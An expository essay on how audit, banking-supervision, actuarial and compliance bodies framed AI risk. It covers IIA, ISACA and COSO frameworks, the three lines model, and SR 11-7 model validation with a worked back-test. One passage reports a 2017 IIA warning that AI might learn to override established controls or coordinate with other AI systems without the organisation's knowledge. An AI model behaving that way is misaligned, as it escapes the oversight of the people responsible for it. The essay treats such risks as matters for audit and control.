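# How the Auditing, Compliance and Risk Professions Understood AI, 2016–2024

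## Four professions and their working vocabulary

Between 2016 and 2024, auditors, banking supervisors, actuaries and compliance lawyers each had to work out what artificial intelligence (AI) was and what could go wrong with it. The term is loose, and British actuaries borrow a definition from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, that covers any machine doing work once reserved for a human or animal brain, including loan-scoring programs and chatbots. Of the four professions, only the actuaries regularly built models. The other three check, or answer for, things that other people rely on, such as a company's accounts, a bank's soundness or a firm's obedience to the law. They encountered AI when organisations began using it in these areas, and they already had professional bodies, rulebooks and a vocabulary mostly older than the technology.

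### Who they are, and what force their documents have

Auditors come in three kinds. External auditors work for accountancy firms and give an opinion on whether a company's financial statements are sound. The company pays the fee, but the work is for shareholders and lenders. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern practice to 1844, when the British Parliament required directors to give investors audited accounts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2021), which writes the international standards, notes that national law often requires such audits. Bodies such as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) train and license the people who apply the standards. Internal auditors examine the organisation that engages them and report to its board. Their worldwide body is the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). IT auditors check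 who has access to computer systems, who can change the programs, and whether the data would survive a crash. Their main association is ISACA.

These bodies' professional standards bind the practitioners who work under them, and a practitioner who breaches them can lose a licence or certificate. The bodies also publish non-binding position papers and frameworks, such as the IIA's AI auditing framework of 2017–18.

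Banking supervisors are public officials who examine banks to keep them solvent and within the law, on behalf of depositors and the public. In the United States, the supervisors are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The Bank of England supervises banks through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The Basel Committee, a forum of central banks and supervisors, agrees on common standards.

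Supervisors can make binding rules, but most of what they wrote about models and AI was guidance. The Federal Reserve Board (2021) confirmed by formal rule that guidance lacks the force of law and that the agencies do not take enforcement action based on it. The OCC does not issue supervisory criticisms for failure to follow it either. Examiners can still object to unsafe practices under banking law, and banks can learn from the guidance what examiners regard as safe. The PRA similarly distinguishes its binding rules from its supervisory statements, which set out expectations and leave room for judgement. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in effect since May 2024, is a supervisory statement. Decisions of the Basel Committee also have no legal force and depend on members' commitment to implement them in their own jurisdictions. The dominant text of the period was the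 2011 American guidance on model risk, which is the risk of harm from decisions based on a model's wrong or misused output. It stood until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve Board's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it.

Actuaries put a price on uncertain events, such as deaths, accidents and long retirements, so that insurers and pension schemes hold enough money to pay. They work for those institutions or for the consultancies that advise them. In Britain the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) represents and regulates the profession, with more than 34,000 members worldwide. In the United States the Society of Actuaries handles education and examinations, while the American Academy of Actuaries covers public policy and professional conduct. IFoA members must personally comply with the *Actuaries' Code* and the institute's profession standards, whoever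 employs them. On UK work they must also follow technical standards from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator for audit and actuarial work. The IFoA also issues advice, such as *Ethical and professional guidance on Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is expressly non-mandatory.

Lawyers and compliance officers tell organisations what the law requires. A lawyer advises a client and owes that client loyalty and confidentiality. A compliance officer is usually an employee who checks whether colleagues follow laws, contracts and internal policies. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary body, publishes model rules of conduct, which bind a lawyer only once a state adopts them, and ethics opinions that interpret the rules. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) trains and certifies people who handle data protection for companies,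 and its publications are not binding. The texts that lawyers and compliance officers work with daily, however, are often binding laws, passed by legislatures and enforced with fines.

Binding codes covered work involving AI because they covered everything a member did, but most rarely mentioned AI by name. Outside legislation, the texts that discussed AI at length were mostly non-binding guidance and discussion papers.

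### Assurance and its two strengths

Suppose a company pays 2,000 people a month through a computer system, and the directors want to know whether it pays them correctly. The head of payroll says it does and may well be right, but is not neutral. The professions address this problem with assurance, a conclusion by someone independent, based on evidence, about whether a subject meets stated criteria.

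The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets the general rules for work of this kind on anything other than past financial statements. Every engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, here the head of payroll, answers for the subject. The assurer, or "practitioner" in the standard, is the accountant the company brings in. The users, here the directors, are the people who will act on the result. The criteria, or benchmarks, are the employment contracts, tax tables and minimum wage. For evidence, the accountant might recalculate a sample of payslips, inspect the log of salary changes, watch a clerk enter a new starter, and ask the bank to confirm what it paid out.

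The assurer cannot be the responsible party, a user, or the party that commissions the work. The responsible party may commission a check on itself, and may be one of the users so long as it is not the only one. Users and the responsible party can belong to the same organisation, and the ICAEW's *The five elements* counts managers and the board as separate parties for this purpose. In an attestation engagement, the responsible party does the measuring and the accountant tests the result. For example, the head of payroll might report how many payments were right, and the accountant would then test that report. In a direct engagement, the accountant measures how many payments were right.

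Assurance depends heavily on the criteria. Two competent accountants would give much the same answer to "did each person receive what the contract states?", but they could not do so for "is the payroll fair?" until somebody wrote down what fair means. The ICAEW lists suitable criteria as relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An assurer who discovers partway through an engagement that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing. One who continues must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one.

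The IAASB recognises two strengths of conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the stronger, the accountant gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and then states a positive opinion, for example, that the company has, in all material respects, paid its staff according to their contracts. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest otherwise. Limited assurance must still raise users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Neither form is a guarantee, since evidence, according to the IAASB, is ordinarily persuasive rather than conclusive. Evidence is also less objective when the subject lies in the future, as an accountant can recalculate last year's payslips but not next year's. An assurer who cannot get the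 evidence, for example because a software supplier refuses access, must not issue a clean conclusion of either strength.

AI researchers sometimes use "assurance" differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as looking back at outcomes and finding fault, whereas assurance also covers processes, runs throughout a system's life and aims at improvement. For accountants, an audit is one kind of assurance engagement, and the word "assurance" does not indicate whether the assurer is friendly. Someone who reads that a system "has received assurance" therefore needs to know which sense the writer meant and, if it was the accountants' sense, what level of assurance was given.

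### Controls, and risk before and after them

Accountants do not recalculate every payslip in a payroll of 24,000 a year. Mökander recounts that since the 1980s auditors have moved from checking past transactions towards assessing the processes that produce them, which means looking at controls. The IIA defines a control very broadly, as any action by management, the board or others that manages risk and makes the organisation more likely to meet its objectives. In daily use, a control is a procedure meant to prevent, detect or correct a particular failure. In a payroll office, a second person approves every change of bank details, which prevents a clerk from diverting a salary. A monthly comparison of names paid against names employed detects "ghost" workers, and a procedure for recovering overpayments corrects errors the other controls did not stop. Each control could be designed only after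 someone had identified the failure it addresses.

The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024), which sets the institute's 2017 and 2024 definitions side by side, includes two terms that help describe what a control achieves. Inherent risk is the risk that exists before management does anything about it, and residual risk is the portion left afterwards. If a company issues 2,000 payslips a month and one in a hundred would be wrong without any checking, the inherent risk is 20 errors a month. If its controls catch nine in ten, the residual risk is two errors, and the board decides whether that is acceptable. The glossary gained both terms only in 2024, although auditors had long used them.

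Its definition of risk also changed, from the possibility of an event that affects objectives to the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Both definitions measure risk against the organisation's objectives. Underpaying an employee clearly counts, because the purpose of a payroll is to pay people correctly. Harm to someone with no connection to the company counts only if avoiding it is one of the company's objectives, whether by choice or because of legal or reputational pressure.

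### The three lines model

Most large organisations assign responsibility for controls using the three lines model, which divides duties between those who run an activity, those who oversee its risks, and internal audit. In the version that The IIA (2020) published as a position paper, the first line includes back-office support as well as serving customers, so a payroll team belongs to it and manages its own risks. The second line consists of specialists in risk, compliance or information security who advise, monitor and challenge the payroll team, for example by checking its minimum wage calculations. Internal audit, the third line, examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. The IIA considers people in second-line roles part of management and never fully independent of it, whatever their reporting lines. Internal auditors cannot give assurance on anything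 for which they were recently responsible, so if internal audit designed the payroll checks, a qualified outsider has to assess them.

The model predates the 2020 paper and was previously called the "three lines of defense". The IIA revised it after critics complained that "defense" described internal audit too narrowly and that "lines" suggested silos, according to the IIA's *The Three Lines Model*. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, traces the first explicit mentions to around 2003 and says the model became very popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. He cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model reported that their organisation followed it.

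Schuett found no high-quality study of the three lines of defense model's effect on risk, only evidence that internal audit by itself does some good. He also collected criticisms of the model. First-line staff are rewarded for profit, second-line staff often lack the expertise to challenge them and may see only what the first line chooses to show, and when several people are in charge, each may assume that another is watching. In 2022 the model was routine in banks and insurers that used AI, but Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies and AI research laboratories leading AI development had adopted it.

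### The AI they met

In 2016 the AI inside a bank or insurer was typically a scoring model. It takes a fixed set of facts about a case, such as an applicant's income, debts and missed payments, and returns a score for the chance that the person will default or that a card payment is fraudulent. Its builders train it for one purpose, on past cases with known outcomes, and can later compare its scores with what happened. The OCC had issued examination guidance on credit scoring in 1997, which it withdrew only with its *Model Risk Management* (2026). Since 1997 the quantity of data had grown, and machine learning, in which the program finds the patterns for itself, had spread. The IFoA's *Treasury Committee* (2025) submission, written for a parliamentary inquiry, dates the institute's first working group on data and modelling to 2016. The institute's first guide for members, in 2021, was about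 data science. That same year the American banking agencies issued a statement on the models that banks use to detect money laundering.

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is a model trained on a vast amount of text to carry out language tasks. ChatGPT was general-purpose AI, meaning it could do many things that nobody had fixed in advance. Employees could start using it without a project, a budget or approval. The payroll office might already have had a fraud model with a stated purpose and a test record. Now a clerk could open a browser and ask a chatbot to explain a tax rule, draft a letter to an underpaid colleague or write a spreadsheet formula, and the company might have no record of this.

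The actuarial bodies reacted within a year. The IFoA's *Risk Alerts* include one on AI dated 6 September 2023. On the same day, the American Academy of Actuaries published *Academy Tackles Evolving Use of AI for Actuaries* (2023), which told members how it was addressing the subject. In late 2024 the IFoA widened its data science guide to cover AI generally, with definitions of generative AI and large language models. By then, according to Bank of England figures cited by the IFoA, 75% of UK financial firms were using some form of AI and another 10% planned to within three years.

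### Frames

Each profession asks different questions about the payroll fraud model and could finish its review without asking the others' questions. An IT auditor asks who can alter the model and whether a log would show the change. A banking supervisor, if the company is a bank, asks whether the scores are accurate and whether staff use them for the purpose the model's builders intended. An actuary asks whether the professional relying on the scores understands them well enough to defend advice based on them. A lawyer asks whether the company may lawfully process the data and whether the model flags one group of employees more often than another.

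A frame, in this sense, is the kind of problem a profession takes AI to be, and it determines what the profession looks for. Frames save effort because each kind of problem comes with established criteria, familiar evidence and people trained to collect it. But Mökander, discussing the comparison between financial audits and audits of AI, warns that an analogy can carry unexamined assumptions from one field into another. The payroll example assumes that the system has a purpose against which it can be tested. This is true of the fraud model, but the clerk can use the chatbot for many different purposes.

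The evidence for these frames comes mostly from the professional bodies' publications, which are an imperfect guide to their members. Committees write them, often after consultation, and the results are positions the institution can defend. A voluntary guide shows what a body wanted its members to consider, which may differ from what they did. There is less evidence of practice. In the first half of 2023 the UK Government Actuary's Department, working for the FRC, surveyed 104 people and interviewed 37 about AI in actuarial work. The researchers sought out actuaries who already used AI, so the findings describe those users better than the profession as a whole.

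## Auditors: AI as an information system under control

Auditors already had a way of dealing with new machines when AI reached them. As businesses moved their accounts onto mainframe computers in the 1950s and 1960s, many auditors worked "around the computer", a practice that Raji, Smart, White and colleagues (2020) recall in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a paper about companies auditing their own algorithms. To check a payroll, the auditor took the timesheets entered into the computer, calculated by hand what a sample of employees should be paid, and compared the results with the printed payslips, without examining the program. The method needed a paper original for every entry, and it could miss a program that paid the sampled employees correctly but a few others wrongly.

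IT auditors later tested the program's calculations as well, and examined the safeguards on access, changes and backups, which they call IT general controls. Ordinary software does the same thing every time, so if a calculation was right when tested and the controls have prevented unapproved changes to the program, auditors can infer that the calculation is still right. They applied this reasoning to mainframes, then to spreadsheets and cloud computing, and from 2017 their professional bodies proposed applying it to AI. Most of the strengths and weaknesses of the resulting guidance depend on how far the inference holds for a system that learns from data.

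### The IIA's framework of 2017–18

The IIA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the first of three papers for internal auditors, described AI as the latest step on a continuum that runs through personal computers, spreadsheets and relational databases, with the potential to disrupt organisations at least as much as many earlier technologies had. It said that internal auditors did not have to become data scientists, and that the profession should approach AI "as it approaches everything", with systematic methods for evaluating risk management, control and governance. Among AI's opportunities it listed the chance to cut errors by replacing human actions with "perfectly repeatable machine actions". That phrase describes a payroll program well, but it is less accurate for a model that its owner retrains every week on new data, and it hardly fits a chatbot.

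The framework begins with strategy. The auditor asks whether the organisation has decided what it wants from AI, whether it is investing, and whether it has plans for the threats and opportunities. Six components follow:

- AI governance: who directs and monitors the organisation's AI, and whether they have the skills to do it.
- Data architecture and infrastructure: how the organisation stores, protects and destroys data, and who owns it.
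- Data quality: whether the data are complete, accurate and reliable.
- Measuring performance: metrics that tie AI to business objectives.
- The human factor: the errors and biases that people build into algorithms, and whether the organisation uses the output legally and ethically.
- The black box factor: the growing difficulty of seeing how algorithms work as they come to learn on their own.

The IIA also gave seven examples of AI risk. People may build their own biases into the technology without noticing, or build in logic errors. Inadequate testing and oversight may lead to ethically questionable results. AI products may cause harm, "resulting in financial and/or reputational damage". Customers may reject the organisation's AI. Competitors may overtake the organisation if it does not invest in AI, and if it does, the investment may not pay off. An auditor working from this list could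 properly report that a company uses too little AI. In keeping with the profession's definition of risk, even the entry about harm covers only the damage to the organisation, not to whoever was harmed.

In its second paper, later in 2017, the IIA rearranged the scheme into three components containing seven elements, and it kept that arrangement in 2018. It put cyber resilience and AI competencies under strategy; data architecture, data quality and performance measurement under governance; and ethics and the black box under the human factor, which it defined as the risk that human error compromises AI's ability to deliver the expected results. The black box, at first treated as a difficulty with the technology, was now under a heading about people, and the audit step that the IIA eventually wrote for it concerns what those people understand.

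The second paper also contains the audit steps for governance and data. The auditor reads the AI policies, checks that the people in charge have the qualifications their jobs require, questions a random sample of employees about the rules, and tests the access controls. To judge whether algorithms and data are reliable, the auditor samples the raw data and verifies that the organisation compares the AI's outcomes with what really happened and corrects the differences. In one 2017 passage, the IIA also warned that AI might weaken internal controls if it learned to override established rules, or if AI systems learned to communicate and "work" together without the organisation's knowledge. The audit step for this risk is to determine whether the organisation's policies provide for periodic "what if" analysis.

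The third paper, from 2018, contains the procedures for bias and the black box. For bias, the IIA told auditors to compare the AI's intended and actual results and, if they differed, to determine whether bias was the cause. For the black box, it told them to verify that the organisation had identified the algorithms and internal mechanisms its AI depended on, then to interview the people responsible for the outcomes and verify that they understood and could explain these mechanisms.

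Neither procedure is enough by itself. The interview establishes that somebody has an explanation, but an auditor without technical help cannot tell whether a fluent explanation is true. The bias procedure starts only when results depart from expectations, and the IIA offered no method for finding the cause. In an example from the same paper, a lender's model rates a borrower with a long, clean repayment record as low risk, but the borrower has relied on tax benefits that will soon expire to make the mortgage payments. Until they expire, actual results match intended ones, so the auditor has nothing to investigate. The IIA also suggested using stress tests, as banks do, to see how AI performs in extreme scenarios. A stress test could catch the lending problem if somebody thought to include that scenario.

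The IIA described all these steps as examples for auditors to adapt, and its three papers include no results from anyone trying them.

### ISACA: controls and governance, not algorithms

ISACA's *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) more bluntly advised IT auditors not to overthink AI. They probably did not examine every network protocol in depth when they first audited cloud computing, it argued, and they need not examine every algorithm now. In ISACA's view, the black box worries people because they assume that IT auditors are responsible for auditing algorithms. ISACA thought model specialists should do that, while IT auditors should look at the governance of AI and at how systems connect. It granted that a basic understanding of algorithms would help, and said that auditors already drew on the OCC's 2011 guidance on model risk.

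The comparison with network protocols is reassuring but weak. A protocol has a published specification and engineers everywhere use the same one, so an auditor who skips it relies on many other people's tests. But when a company trains a model on its own customers' data, nobody independent examines it unless the auditor or a specialist does.

ISACA took its criteria from COBIT 2019, its own framework for governing information technology, which divides the work into 40 objectives such as managing strategy, vendors, data and security. The auditor uses COBIT to list the risks of an AI project in a matrix, with the related controls beside each one. ISACA gives four examples of risk in an AI strategy, all of which would also apply to a cloud strategy: IT plans that do not match business needs, plans that conflict with the organisation's expectations, poor translation of strategy into tactical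 plans, and governance that holds nobody accountable.

ISACA proposed applying a COBIT practice, DSS06.05, to AI so that audit trails would contain enough information for someone to understand the rationale behind every AI decision. The practice, part of the objective on business process controls, requires an organisation to trace its business information to an originating event and an accountable person. The organisation captures source information, evidence and the record of transactions, decides how long to keep them, and disposes of them accordingly. COBIT suggests measuring success by the number of incidents in which staff cannot recover a transaction's history and by the completeness of the log.

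That last step requires a more informative log than the COBIT activities provide. A record of the inputs and the version in use nearly explains a decision made by a program with written rules, because anyone can look up the rule. When a model has thousands of learned weights, an engineer can use the same record to reproduce the decision but not to state the reason for it. ISACA also asked auditors to consider, for each record, whether the AI's decision seems appropriate given the inputs and the use case. COBIT does not define "appropriate", so the auditor has to find a definition elsewhere.

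Hans Nieuwlands, who led the IIA's Dutch institute, disagreed with ISACA's division of labour, arguing in the 2017 series that audit needs to "address the logic used in the design of the algorithms". ISACA's view spread more widely than his. The British internal auditors' institute later reprinted ISACA's formula, "controls and governance, not algorithms", in the IIA's *Auditing artificial intelligence*.

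### A retailer's recommendation system

The IIA's own example of AI in a product, a retailer that customises its offers from customers' purchase histories, illustrates these ideas well. Suppose an online shop shows every visitor ten products chosen by a model trained on past orders, and its managers want sales per customer to rise by 6%. An internal auditor who follows both bodies would collect roughly the following.

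| Evidence | Source of the step | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, policies and job descriptions | IIA and IIA | Somebody has authority over the system and has written down its purpose |
| A sample of raw purchase records, checked against the order system | IIA | The model learns from orders that really happened |
| The list of people with access, and tests of it | IIA | Only authorised staff can reach the model and its data |
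| Log entries for a sample of recommendations | ISACA | The shop can reconstruct what it showed, to whom and from which data |
| A comparison of intended and actual results | IIA | The system meets, or misses, the managers' target |
| Interviews with the people answerable for results | IIA | They can give an account of how the model works |

Some of this evidence is strong. An auditor who draws 60 recommendations at random and finds a complete record for each can be about 95% confident that fewer than one recommendation in twenty lacks a record. If one in twenty did, a sample of 60 with no missing records would occur less than 5% of the time. The checks would also find real faults. The sample of purchase data might show that the model counts returned goods as purchases, so a customer who returned a coat sees more coats. The access tests might show that a departed contractor can still alter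 the model. Management can correct both faults, which benefits every customer.

Suppose the model serves most customers well but has learned little about a minority who place few, unusual orders. Sales rise by 7% among 90% of customers and fall by 3% among the other 10%. If both groups previously spent the same per head, the average rise is the 6% the managers wanted. An auditor following the IIA's bias procedure would compare intended with actual results, find no difference, and stop. Breaking the figures down by type of customer would reveal the problem, but the procedure gives the auditor no reason to do this and no guidance about which types to compare.

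A harder case is a customer who buys a lot of wine. The model recommends more, and the customer buys it. The log is complete, the data are accurate and sales are up. An auditor asked whether the recommendation seems appropriate, given the inputs and the use case, would probably say yes. If the shop had a written rule against promoting alcohol to people who seem to drink heavily, the same log entry would be evidence of a breach. Without the rule, the auditor is in the same position as with the "fair" payroll.

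An auditor could use this evidence to conclude that the shop's controls over its recommendation system meet COBIT, but not that the recommendations are good for the people who receive them.

### Revisions from 2021 to 2026

The next attempts came from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, which publishes widely used frameworks for internal control and for enterprise risk management, meaning the management of all an organisation's risks together. Five accounting, finance and audit bodies fund it, including the IIA. *Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Calagna, Cassidy and Park, 2021), written for COSO by staff at the accountancy firm Deloitte, argued that AI needs governance and controls, just as software development and financial reporting do, because people build it by writing code. It aimed to help companies adopt AI. In a Deloitte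 survey, 56% of adopters had said that their organisations were slowing down because of the risks, and the paper recommended managing the risks better instead.

They did add to the older reasoning about software by describing how a model is built, from defining the problem to monitoring it in use, and by warning that its performance can degrade when the world around it changes. A model that predicts electricity consumption, for example, needs updating as households install solar panels. Otherwise its predictions can become wrong even though nobody has changed the program and every change control has worked.

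In August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, the IIA's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* reviewed the institute's 2017 framework and concluded that it "remains largely relevant and useful in most internal audit areas". The paper, published as information rather than formal guidance, went through the framework's six components and found that each still applied. Headings as broad as "governance" and "data quality" would apply to almost any technology, so the finding gives little indication of whether the procedures beneath them would work on a chatbot.

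Other material in the same brief suggested that AI differed from earlier systems. The IIA said that if someone teaches a traditional system that one shade of red is blue, it will get that shade wrong, whereas an AI system will go on to mistake every shade of red for blue. Eric Wilson, an internal audit director interviewed for the brief, called parts of these systems "so starkly different" from earlier ones that auditors may not understand what they are doing. He had helped a former employer combine data science, software robots and AI into one system. His team first wrote a set of controls for each part, much like IT general controls, then realised that it also needed controls over how the parts interacted and how far the AI could modify the others. He also asked about limiting efficiency so that people could keep up with what a system was doing. The 2017 framework included none of this,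 although Wilson thought it ahead of its time.

The IIA soon rewrote its AI auditing framework. *An Updated Auditing Framework for the Ever-Changing World of AI* (2024) announced a four-part version early in the year, and the IIA's main website dates the framework 13 September (IIA 2024). The new version replaced the strategy-and-components scheme with three domains that match the three lines model: governance by the board, management by those who run and oversee AI, and internal audit.

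The rewrite is more practical about general-purpose tools. The auditor begins by asking several departments how people use AI, because many organisations do not manage it centrally. The auditor and management then build or review an inventory that lists each use, its goal, its users, the tool, the risks and the person who supervises it. The IIA adds an acceptable-use policy for all employees and a formal process for requesting AI. These steps would at least uncover the payroll clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot, whom a review of approved projects would miss.

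The IIA now tells auditors facing a black-box system to document what nobody in the organisation knows about it, keep the board informed of the possible effects, and advise on a remedy. For example, if a supplier will not describe its training data, the auditor records the gap. If biased outputs then appear, the auditor tells the board that the training data may be the cause, and the organisation might move to a supplier with better documentation. This is more honest than an interview in which somebody must claim to understand the algorithm, but it still depends on someone noticing the biased outputs.

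The IIA also concedes that internal auditors may never know all the inner workings of an AI system. Since the system turns an input into an output, they should mainly aim to help the organisation assess whether the input data are as accurate as possible and to understand how the organisation examines the output. The institute observes that auditors already do this with business applications. Auditors who worked around the mainframe took a similar approach, but they could calculate the correct payslip by hand, which no auditor can do for an AI system's recommendation.

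The IIA's guidance is less clear about how strong a conclusion the work can support. In the full framework, the IIA says internal audit will probably be able to give only limited assurance, because AI is complex and changes quickly. Later in the document, it describes reasonable assurance as a high but not absolute probability that controls mitigate the risks, and advises auditors to apply the same logic to AI. The IIA's web page for the framework states that it "emphasizes reasonable assurance". A board that reads only the web page may expect this stronger level of assurance.

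The biggest departure came with COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance* (Lamb, 2026) presented it to internal auditors in the IIA's magazine. COSO kept its 2013 internal control framework, with its five components and 17 principles, but dropped the assumption that results are repeatable. Its earlier guidance on software robots covered programs that follow fixed rules. Generative AI is probabilistic and can produce wrong answers that sound confident, so COSO advises organisations to treat each output as a claim that needs evidence. It sorts uses of the technology into eight types, such as extracting data, processing transactions and producing forecasts, and sets out controls for each. It also treats prompts as controlled settings, with version histories, approvals and a way to reverse changes.

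Under COSO's definition, management relies on AI in financial reporting when the AI's output is part of the evidence that a control is well designed or working. If a system matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves them after looking only at the system's output, management is relying on the AI, and the company must keep the prompt, the settings, the model version and enough evidence to satisfy an auditor. If an employee repeats the matching on all or a sample of the items, management is not relying on the AI, and COSO allows the company to keep less evidence.

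COSO lists five ways to check AI outputs: human review, tests on prepared cases that include unusual ones, comparison between independent models, continuous monitoring for anomalies, and validation by outsiders. In one of its examples, a system posts accounting entries automatically only when its confidence in a match exceeds a threshold that staff have validated, and sends the rest to a person. Changing the threshold requires several approvals, and staff sample the results afterwards. Here the approval process and the test of results depend on each other, which ISACA's 2018 advice had not required. COSO describes the goal of documentation as "traceability, not paperwork", and asks for enough to establish what the organisation evaluated, who approved it and when it changed.

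The IIA's other recent material focuses more on governance. The IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* are questionnaires for audit committees, risk managers and boards. *The Catalyst for Strong AI Governance* compares controls to the brakes on a car, which give drivers confidence because they know they can stop.

### Sound paperwork around a bad system

There is a good case for auditing the process. A test of an AI system describes the system on the day of the test, but a supplier may update the model a week later, and the organisation needs change controls to know that its test is out of date. A retailer may also run dozens of models, and an auditor who finds that one team deploys them all without testing has learned something about each one. The process audit often has to come first, because a specialist can do little with a system that has no logs, owner or statement of purpose.

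The objection is that an organisation can have excellent documents, trained staff and complete logs and still run a system that does harm. A case in the IIA's second paper illustrates the problem, although the institute used it for another purpose. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that advertisers on Facebook could use its targeting tools to exclude people of certain races. A year later it reported that the tools let advertisers aim at people who described themselves as ethnic "haters". Facebook responded by clarifying its policies and tightening enforcement, adding human review, and working on a way for users to report abuse. The IIA matched these remedies to the governance, ethics and performance measurement parts of its framework.

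The match is close, but it came after reporters had found the fault. An auditor who applied the framework to Facebook in 2015 might have found advertising policies, named owners and healthy performance reports. Finding the problem would have required trying to place an advertisement that excluded a race, which the IIA's procedures don't suggest. Like the controls themselves, an audit of controls covers only failures that someone foresaw.

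The two positions are closer than they look, because a process can include a serious attempt to find out how the system affects people. An auditor's confirmation that this attempt took place is very useful, but if the organisation measures only sales, the auditor can confirm only that it did so. COSO's 2026 guidance moved towards examining effects on people by making tests of outputs part of the controls, though the organisation still chooses what to test for.

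ISACA's answer in 2018 was that model specialists would examine the algorithm itself. That was reasonable advice for an IT auditor in an American bank, where supervisors had expected since 2011 that people independent of a model's builders would check it. The online shop had no such supervisor and quite possibly no model specialist.

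## Banking supervisors: AI as a model that may be wrong

American banks employed model specialists because their supervisors expected it. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) describes how a bank should build, check and use the mathematical models behind its lending, trading and capital planning. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied it. The OCC's earlier guidance, from 2000, had concentrated on checking models, while the 2011 text covered every stage of a model's life. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the 2011 guidance in June 2017 (OCC, 2026).

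When machine learning spread through banking, supervisors treated it as a new way of building models and applied the approach they already used for loan-scoring formulas. They reasoned that a model simplifies the world, so it will sometimes be wrong, and someone other than its builder should find out how wrong before the bank relies on it.

### Two ways for a model to do damage

The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs can include expert judgement as long as the output is a number. A loan-scoring formula that returns a 4% chance of default is a model, and an analyst's spreadsheet that forecasts next year's bad debts can be one too. A written opinion on the housing market is not a model, but the agencies added in a footnote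 that banks should also put such qualitative methods through a rigorous control process.

The agencies wrote that model risk comes from "decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs and reports", so a bad formula that nobody uses carries none. They traced the risk to two main causes. The first is error in the model, such as an unsuitable sample of borrowers or a coding mistake, which makes its results inaccurate for their intended purpose. The second is misuse of a sound model. A bank can do this without bad intent, for example by applying a credit model built on salaried employees to the self-employed, or by using the same model unchanged while its customers' behaviour changes.

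The agencies wrote that model risk could lead to financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. Under that list, a model's wrongful rejection of a reliable borrower counts only as lost business or a possible embarrassment, much as in the IIA's list of AI risks. The agencies also wrote that model risk grows with a model's complexity, uncertainty about its inputs and assumptions, the breadth of its use and its potential impact. A large language model used across a whole bank would rank near the top by those measures.

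### Effective challenge and validation

The guiding principle of the 2011 guidance is "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. The agencies said this takes incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has little incentive to object if their bonus depends on the volume of lending, lacks competence if they cannot follow the mathematics, and lacks influence if the head of lending can ignore them.

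The agencies did not trust the model's users to provide this challenge. Users know the business and notice odd results, but they are less likely to question an error that favours them. Loan officers with sales targets will complain sooner about a model that rejects too many applicants than about one that approves too many.

Banks put the principle into practice through validation, which the agencies described as verifying that a model performs as expected, in line with its design objectives and business uses. The agencies generally expected validators to be people who neither built nor used the model, and they applied the same standard to models bought from suppliers. Internal auditors then assess whether the whole arrangement works. Validation goes further than the IIA's interview about a black box because validators have the skill to test the builders' explanation.

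Validation has three parts. In the first, validators evaluate the model's conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of its design. For a credit model, they ask why the builders chose the debt-to-income ratio as a predictor, whether published research supports the choice, and whether the borrowers in the data resemble the bank's own. They also change the inputs slightly. If a 1% rise in an applicant's income doubles the predicted chance of default, the model is probably unstable.

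Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the model. Staff check that the data still arrive complete and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They also compare the results with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's scores. The agencies wanted banks to record every time an employee overrode the model and to treat a high rate of overrides as a sign that the model needs revision.

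The third part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes. Its best-known form is the back-test, which uses data from a period not used to develop the model.

### A back-test, and a chatbot

Suppose a credit model predicts that 4% of 10,000 new loans will default within a year, and 6% do. Even a perfect model would miss slightly, because chance affects which borrowers lose a job or fall ill. If each loan defaults independently with probability *p*, the share of *n* loans that default has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the default rate should fall within two standard errors of the forecast, between 3.6% and 4.4%. The model's error of two percentage points is about ten standard errors, far more than chance in individual loans could explain.

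The bank then has to find the cause. Perhaps the model divided the loans into a safer half, with predicted defaults of 2%, and a riskier half, with 6%. If the halves defaulted at 3% and 9%, the model ranked borrowers correctly but understated their risk in the same proportion, and the bank can scale up the estimates. If both halves defaulted at 6%, the model failed to separate good borrowers from bad ones, and the bank needs a new model.

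The calculation assumes that loans default independently, but a recession puts many borrowers out of work at once. With a correlation of only 0.01 between any two loans, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9,999 × 0.01), or about ten. The miss that looked impossible is then about one standard error, which one bad year could explain. The agencies warned that back-testing is not a mechanical process with unambiguous results, and they suggested looking at many forecasts under different conditions. For models with long horizons, they also wanted early-warning measures, because a bank cannot wait 25 years to learn whether a mortgage model works.

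A back-test also cannot show which rejected applicants would have repaid, because the bank never lent to them.

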